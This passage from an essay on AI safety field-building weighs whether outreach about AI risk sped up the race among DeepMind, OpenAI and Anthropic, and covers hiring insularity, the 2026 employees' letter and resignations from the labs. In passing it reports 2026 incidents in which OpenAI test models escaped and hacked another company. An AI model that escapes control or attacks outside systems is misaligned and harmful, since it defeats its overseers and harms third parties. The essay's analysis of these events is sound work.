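People also disagree about which jobs count as success. Bergal's examples include researchers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that such work at frontier labs does more harm than good, partly because techniques for inspecting and aligning models also help companies turn them into products. In MATS's own career data, eight alumni work in safety roles for every one in a role that makes AI more capable. If three of those eight work at frontier labs and a critic counts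 them as harmful, the ratio of helpful to harmful roles drops from 8:1 to 5:4. A donor therefore has to decide whether safety work at frontier labs is good before using a program's placement figures.

### A field that hires people it knows

Many of the professionals in those interviews felt that employers were looking for signs that candidates belonged to the AI safety community. Five people on the hiring side described screening for familiarity with it, such as by asking which events a candidate had attended and checking whether they knew its vocabulary. Such screening could exclude an engineer with twenty years' experience but let through a student who had spent a summer in Berkeley.

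Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes AI safety as a field whose funders, researchers and lab employees often share offices, friends and romantic partners. A small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism pays for much of the training. Researchers often publish on Less Wrong or post papers before peer review. Transformer argues that the community can mistake agreement among friends for truth, and that its ideas get too little outside scrutiny. Academics who study language software complained that newcomers to the field rediscover methods that already exist. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient, which is part of the same circle.

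People inside the field told Transformer that these habits save time. Alex Altair, who was recruiting for a small research group, said it was much easier to hire someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. Hobbhahn said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is far too slow for research on the newest models. The community also worked almost alone for close to a decade, so its members unsurprisingly know one another.

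The employers MATS Research interviewed gave another reason. They have so little time to supervise people that they can't risk a bad hire, and they trust the word of a colleague who has worked with a candidate far more than a degree or an interview. This is sensible for each employer, but when they all hire this way, it is hard for anyone without the right acquaintances to enter the field.

The experts in the 2023 survey were divided on how closely the field should stay tied to effective altruism. Most told Justen and colleagues that engaging with the movement improved people's safety work, although the center had chosen whom to ask. Most also thought that organizations wanting to contribute to AI safety should drop effective altruism from their branding. Those who worked on governance felt especially strongly that the field should include many more people from outside the movement.

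Some employers have asked programs to write a standard evaluation of each graduate, which would give graduates they don't know a reference they trust. Kairos is building a shared database of participants and job applicants for a similar purpose. Both could help outsiders who have already been admitted to a program. But MATS is now nearly as hard to get into as Harvard, and a programmer who has only heard a talk at work would still need to get into a program first.

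## Whether outreach helped to start the race between AI companies

Outreach can also recruit people who make the problem worse. Critics of the early outreach to technologists say this happened at the top of the industry. In their view, ambitious people heard that superintelligence was possible and would matter more than anything else, and then set out to build it.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said much the same about Yudkowsky in a post of February 3, 2023, reproduced on the blog Smoking Robot. He wrote that Yudkowsky had in his opinion "done more to accelerate AGI [artificial general intelligence] than anyone else." Altman said that Yudkowsky had interested "many of us" in AGI, had helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took the idea seriously, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

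The charge against outreach combines four claims:

1. Outreach influenced the founders of the leading AI companies.
2. Without that influence, neither they nor anyone else would have built similar companies as soon.
3. Those companies made AI advance faster.
4. The added speed made a catastrophe more likely.

The charge holds only if all four claims are true. Someone who is 80 percent confident in each claim, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only about 41 percent confident in the charge (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41).

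### Yudkowsky's introduction and DeepMind's first money

In 2010 the neuroscientist Demis Hassabis and two colleagues in Britain were looking for money for DeepMind, which aimed to build a machine that could do anything a brain can do. Few investors cared about AI at the time. *Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023) reports that all three founders had some connection to Yudkowsky, who introduced Hassabis to Peter Thiel. Hassabis spent a year preparing to meet Thiel, and at a party in Thiel's house he talked about chess, as he had planned, to win Thiel's attention. Thiel and his firm invested £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) and became DeepMind's first major investors.

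According to LittleSis, a database of powerful people's connections, the meeting took place at Yudkowsky's annual AI conference (the Singularity Summit). Both accounts could be true if the party was held alongside the conference. Either way, Hassabis met Thiel through people MIRI had brought together.

Yudkowsky probably did not give Hassabis the idea for DeepMind. Fast Company Middle East recounts that sixteen years before starting the company, Hassabis worked on *Theme Park*, a game whose AI reacted to each player, and that he later took degrees in computer science and neuroscience. He also prepared for a year to meet an investor, which suggests he had already decided what he wanted to build. Yudkowsky's introduction got him money when it was hard to find.

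Thiel also had motives that had little to do with outreach. According to a review of *The Infinity Machine*, a 2026 book about Hassabis, Thiel was comfortable backing DeepMind partly because so few others would. By late 2012 he had stopped investing in it because AI had become too expensive and too mainstream. But he had been giving money to MIRI since 2006, so a plan to build general intelligence must have sounded less strange to him than to most investors.

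Elon Musk's investment followed much more directly from a warning. About two years after the meeting with Thiel, Musk told Hassabis that he planned to colonize Mars to escape dangers on Earth. Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines did not follow people there. Musk had not thought of that and was speechless. He soon invested in DeepMind to be closer to the technology. But the warning came from someone raising money for an AI company, so safety advocates are not solely to blame for its effect.

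### From Bostrom's book to OpenAI

Musk recommended *Superintelligence* on Twitter in August 2014 and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In a February 2015 blog post, Altman called the book the best thing he had seen on the subject. The Puerto Rico conference took place between those two dates. The podcast episode *The Scouts* describes a meeting in 2015 that brought AI builders such as Hassabis and Ilya Sutskever together with Musk, Bostrom, Yudkowsky and others who were worried about AI. Musk and Sutskever helped to found OpenAI later that year.

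Emails that came out in Musk's later lawsuit against Altman show how worry about AI led to a plan to build it. On May 25, 2015, Altman told Musk that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI, and that if so, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first." Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* quotes this message and a later one in which Musk feared DeepMind's "one mind to rule the world philosophy."

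A month later Altman proposed a lab of seven to ten people. A foundation would own the technology, and safety would be a "first-class requirement." He also had a letter calling for regulation ready, and thought it best to start the lab before releasing it. Musk replied, "Agree on all" (Tech Emails, *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*).

This looks like a documented case of the competition frame that Karnofsky warned about. Both men took the danger seriously. But Altman's reasoning in the email had a gap, because he did not consider that a new competitor may bring AI sooner even if nobody can stop it.

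Musk has also said he helped to found OpenAI because of a quarrel with Larry Page, then Google's chief executive, at Musk's birthday party in July 2015. Page wanted digital minds to compete with people and called Musk a "specieist" for taking humanity's side. Musk later called the quarrel the last straw, and it may have strengthened his commitment, but he had already agreed in June to Altman's plan for the lab.

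Altman's remark about Yudkowsky is good evidence that Yudkowsky influenced him, since Altman should know what interested him in AGI and why he started a company. It is much weaker evidence that Yudkowsky did more than anyone else, since Altman can't know what Hassabis would have done without the introduction. Alton's *The end is nigh* also gives Yudkowsky credit for OpenAI, but that claim comes from Altman, so it is not independent evidence. Altman also had a motive to credit Yudkowsky, one of his harshest critics, because doing so gave Yudkowsky a share of the responsibility for OpenAI.

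It is also unclear which of Yudkowsky's messages Altman meant. Yudkowsky had promoted smarter-than-human AI before he began warning about it. If Altman and his friends became interested through the early writing, the charge applies more to promoting superintelligence than to outreach about its dangers. But Altman's 2015 emails suggest that the danger also mattered to him.

### Anthropic's split from OpenAI

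Dario Amodei had heard the argument for AI risk long before he ran a company. He was at the 2013 meeting where MIRI's leaders and Karnofsky disagreed about how hard it is to persuade people. He later led OpenAI's work on GPT-3. According to Metz and colleagues, he thought the lab's 2019 deal with Microsoft, which brought in $1 billion, was making it too commercial. He and others asked the board to remove Altman, and left when that failed. In 2021 about 15 of them started Anthropic to build AI under very tight controls.

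Two of Anthropic's first investors, Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, were also major funders of work on AI risk. Tallinn's fund had earlier owned about 1 percent of DeepMind. By the end of 2023, Amazon had agreed to invest $4 billion in Anthropic and Google another $2 billion.

All of these founders reasoned in the same way. DeepMind's founders believed that they could protect the world because they understood the risks. Musk and Altman did not trust DeepMind or Google, and Amodei's group did not trust Altman. People who believe that AI is dangerous and that the current leader is careless have a reason to start another company, and the next group of worried people may see that company as careless too. Outreach can have this effect by persuading only a few people, if they are rich or exceptionally able.

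### Whether others would have built it anyway

In the fall of 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two graduate students at the University of Toronto showed that a neural network could recognize objects in photographs with surprising accuracy. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, offered them $12 million to join. Hinton turned the offer down and held an auction, in which Baidu, Google, Microsoft and DeepMind bid. DeepMind soon dropped out. Hinton stopped the auction at $44 million, while the price was still rising, because he and his students wanted to work for Google.

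None of these events depended on Yudkowsky or Bostrom. The large companies saw a method that worked and could afford to hire the people who understood it. Google and Facebook were both trying to acquire DeepMind by the end of that year. Computing power was also getting cheaper, so the experiments that produced today's models would have become affordable to more companies.

Masayoshi Son, the founder of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, might be another example of someone who needed no persuading. Naked Capitalism's *Coffee Break* (2025) quotes Alok Sama, a former SoftBank executive, who recalls Son talking obsessively about AI and the singularity ten years before ChatGPT. SoftBank has since put $40 billion into OpenAI. But Kurzweil and the Summits had done much to spread the word "singularity", so the same ideas may have reached Son too.

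It is harder to show that these companies would have bet on ever larger language models as early as OpenAI did. The review of *The Infinity Machine* says that DeepMind underestimated the value of scale around 2019 and fell behind for a while. Bill Gates, who had good reason to follow the subject, told Altman in early 2022 that he doubted large language models could work, and wanted to see one pass an advanced high-school biology exam. That August, OpenAI brought GPT-4 to his house, and it got 59 of 60 multiple-choice questions right. After OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, Google rushed to release its own chatbot, and its share price still fell.

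OpenAI probably made the commercial race start earlier. Google had the researchers and computers to build a similar product, but it might have waited if it had no competitor. From this record, an acceleration of one to several years seems plausible to me, though no one has measured it. An acceleration of decades is very hard to reconcile with what the large companies were already doing in 2012.

Founders and investors often defend themselves by saying that somebody else would have built or funded AI if they hadn't. Tallinn has given this answer to people who ask why he invests in what he fears. He thinks they wrongly assume that AI would not have happened without his money, or would have happened much more slowly. But he accepts that the criticism is fair when applied to everyone who reasons as he does. One worried investor who stays out changes little, because another investor buys the shares.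 If all the worried investors, founders and engineers had stayed out after 2010, OpenAI and Anthropic would probably not exist in anything like their present form.

### Whether the added speed raised the risk

Getting powerful AI sooner leaves less time to learn how to control it. Against this, the outreach that reached founders also helped to create the field of AI safety. Suppose that with outreach, 1,000 people work on safety for ten years before dangerous systems arrive. Without it, the systems arrive two years later, but only 250 people work on safety:

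1,000 × 10 = 10,000 years of work

250 × 12 = 3,000 years of work

Under these invented numbers, outreach leaves the world better prepared despite the lost time. The comparison overstates the benefit of outreach, because some work has to happen in sequence and a larger staff can't make up for two lost years. Laws and treaties are also slow, however many people want them. And advocates might have recruited the researchers without introducing a founder to an investor.

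Some people think an early start was safer. Altman has argued for beginning soon and advancing gradually, so that society can adapt. If the price of computing halves every two years, a company that began six years later could buy eight times as much computing for the same money. It might then pass in months through stages that took the actual companies years, and researchers would have no weaker models to study first. This argument works only if an early start slows the later stages. Companies now spend so much more on computing than they did in 2015 that they may have lost much of that benefit.

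The number of competitors may matter more than the date. A single leading company can pause for six months and still lead, but a company with two close rivals can't count on that. "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners," Jacob Coxon told Mills (2026) in *Scoop* after leaving Anthropic. If outreach helped to turn one serious AGI project into three, that was probably its most harmful effect.

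### Whether worried founders made the companies more careful

One participant in an online debate about Yudkowsky's record thought the outcome was much better than he had expected ten years earlier, when he feared that AGI would come from finance or from a large company that gave no thought to the danger.

DeepMind's sale gives this view some support. The founders would sell only to a buyer who agreed to keep their technology out of military use and put AGI under an independent ethics board. Mark Zuckerberg offered more money but refused the conditions, so they sold to Google for $650 million. They evidently cared enough about the conditions to accept less money. But the ethics board didn't meet until August 2015, and by then Musk, who hosted the meeting, was planning a rival lab.

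AI companies have found it hard to keep promises while competing. *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Anthropic dropped its pledge to halt development of its models if it could not control their risks. After the break-outs in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated. But OpenAI told reporters that on August 28 it had begun training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released, according to Nolan.

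Suppose the chance of catastrophe would have been 20 percent without outreach and the race raised it to 24 percent. To make up for the added speed, careful founders would have to cut the risk by a sixth, back to 20 percent. Ethics boards and broken pledges don't seem to reduce it that much. Alignment research inside the companies might, but only if it works on systems far more capable than today's.

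### The employees' letter of July 2026

On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development." *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao among the signatories. The number of signatories later reached 1,324, including Sutskever, according to the programmer Willison.

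The signers wanted governments and companies to be able to slow down later, for example by having ways to check that a rival has slowed down too. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) quotes their warning of "a real risk" that AI will advance beyond people's ability to understand or control it.

The signatures are better evidence of belief than most surveys. The signers know the technology and put their names to the warning, and many presumably own shares that a slowdown could make less valuable. But their employers made signing easier. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, and Altman said OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Nobody knows how many employees saw the letter and declined to sign.

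The letter can't show what made its signers concerned. Some had read Bostrom as students and joined a lab as a result. Others may have started to worry only a week before the letter, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped and hacked another company. Safety-minded people also choose to work at companies like Anthropic, so their numbers there partly reflect who applied.

Yoshua Bengio's account of how he changed his mind suggests that arguments and events work together. In *Bengio*, an open letter to AI researchers (Bengio, 2026), he writes that he played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he could not face the idea that his life's work might do harm. After ChatGPT, he could no longer play them down. He already knew the argument about risk, so he could see why ChatGPT was a cause for concern. A researcher who had never heard that argument might have seen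 it only as good news.

### Staying in the labs or leaving

Coxon resigned in September after three years of research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and gave up his equity to do so. He said that people at OpenAI had not fully taken in what was at stake. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they were "locked in a race to get there first" because they trusted no rival to be as responsible. If he is right, further persuasion would do little at Anthropic, because people there already believe the argument but draw a different conclusion from it.

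Two of his former colleagues publicly agreed with much of this but stayed at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. Samuel Marks, who leads another team, wrote that the more senior employees are, the more they worry. He said the companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

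In October Bengio asked people who put safety first to leave the frontier labs. He granted that those who stay have far more information and resources than outsiders. But he thought safety work at the companies was not slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also wanted recruits for LawZero, a nonprofit he had founded that tries to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it.

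Joe Benton had already left Anthropic's safety team for METR, an independent organization that tests AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, by contrast, left the funder Open Philanthropy to join Anthropic and help decide what character its Claude models should have.

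Whether someone should leave depends partly on who would replace them. If a lab fills a safety post with someone equally good and equally worried, the departure changes almost nothing except what the person who left can do and say outside. If the replacement worries less, the lab becomes a little more careless. A large group leaving together could delay a company's work and would be much harder for a government to ignore, but nobody can arrange that alone. *Pacing the Frontier* described a similar problem among the companies, in which no lab believes it can slow down by itself.

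The dispute also affects how to judge outreach, because advocates spent years encouraging talented people to take safety jobs at AI companies. Outreach deserves some credit if those people have made the models safer. But if their work has mainly helped the companies ship new models, outreach has contributed skilled workers to the race, as well as founders.

### Why the charge applies less to outreach today

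In 2010, an investor who heard that somebody might build general intelligence learned something few of his competitors believed. Nobody in technology is in that position now. By September 2026, Anthropic was reportedly preparing to sell shares at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was aiming for more than $1 trillion. In August, Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported that the heads of the leading companies were announcing that the singularity was close.

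A programmer who attends a talk on AI risk in 2026 has therefore already heard that AI will be powerful, mostly from people selling it. They may not have heard why a capable system could act against its makers, or why this would be dangerous no matter who built it. Another talk adds very little to the excitement about AI, so it is unlikely to speed up AI development the way a conversation with Thiel or Musk once could.

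Some outreach could still contribute to the race between AI companies. An exceptional engineer might respond by joining a frontier lab, and a rich one might decide that the world needs another AI company, run by responsible people. A national security official might mainly take away that whoever wins the race will rule. Speakers can reduce these risks by explaining what happened after 2010, when several groups of people worried about AI each started a company to make it safer and ended up racing one another.
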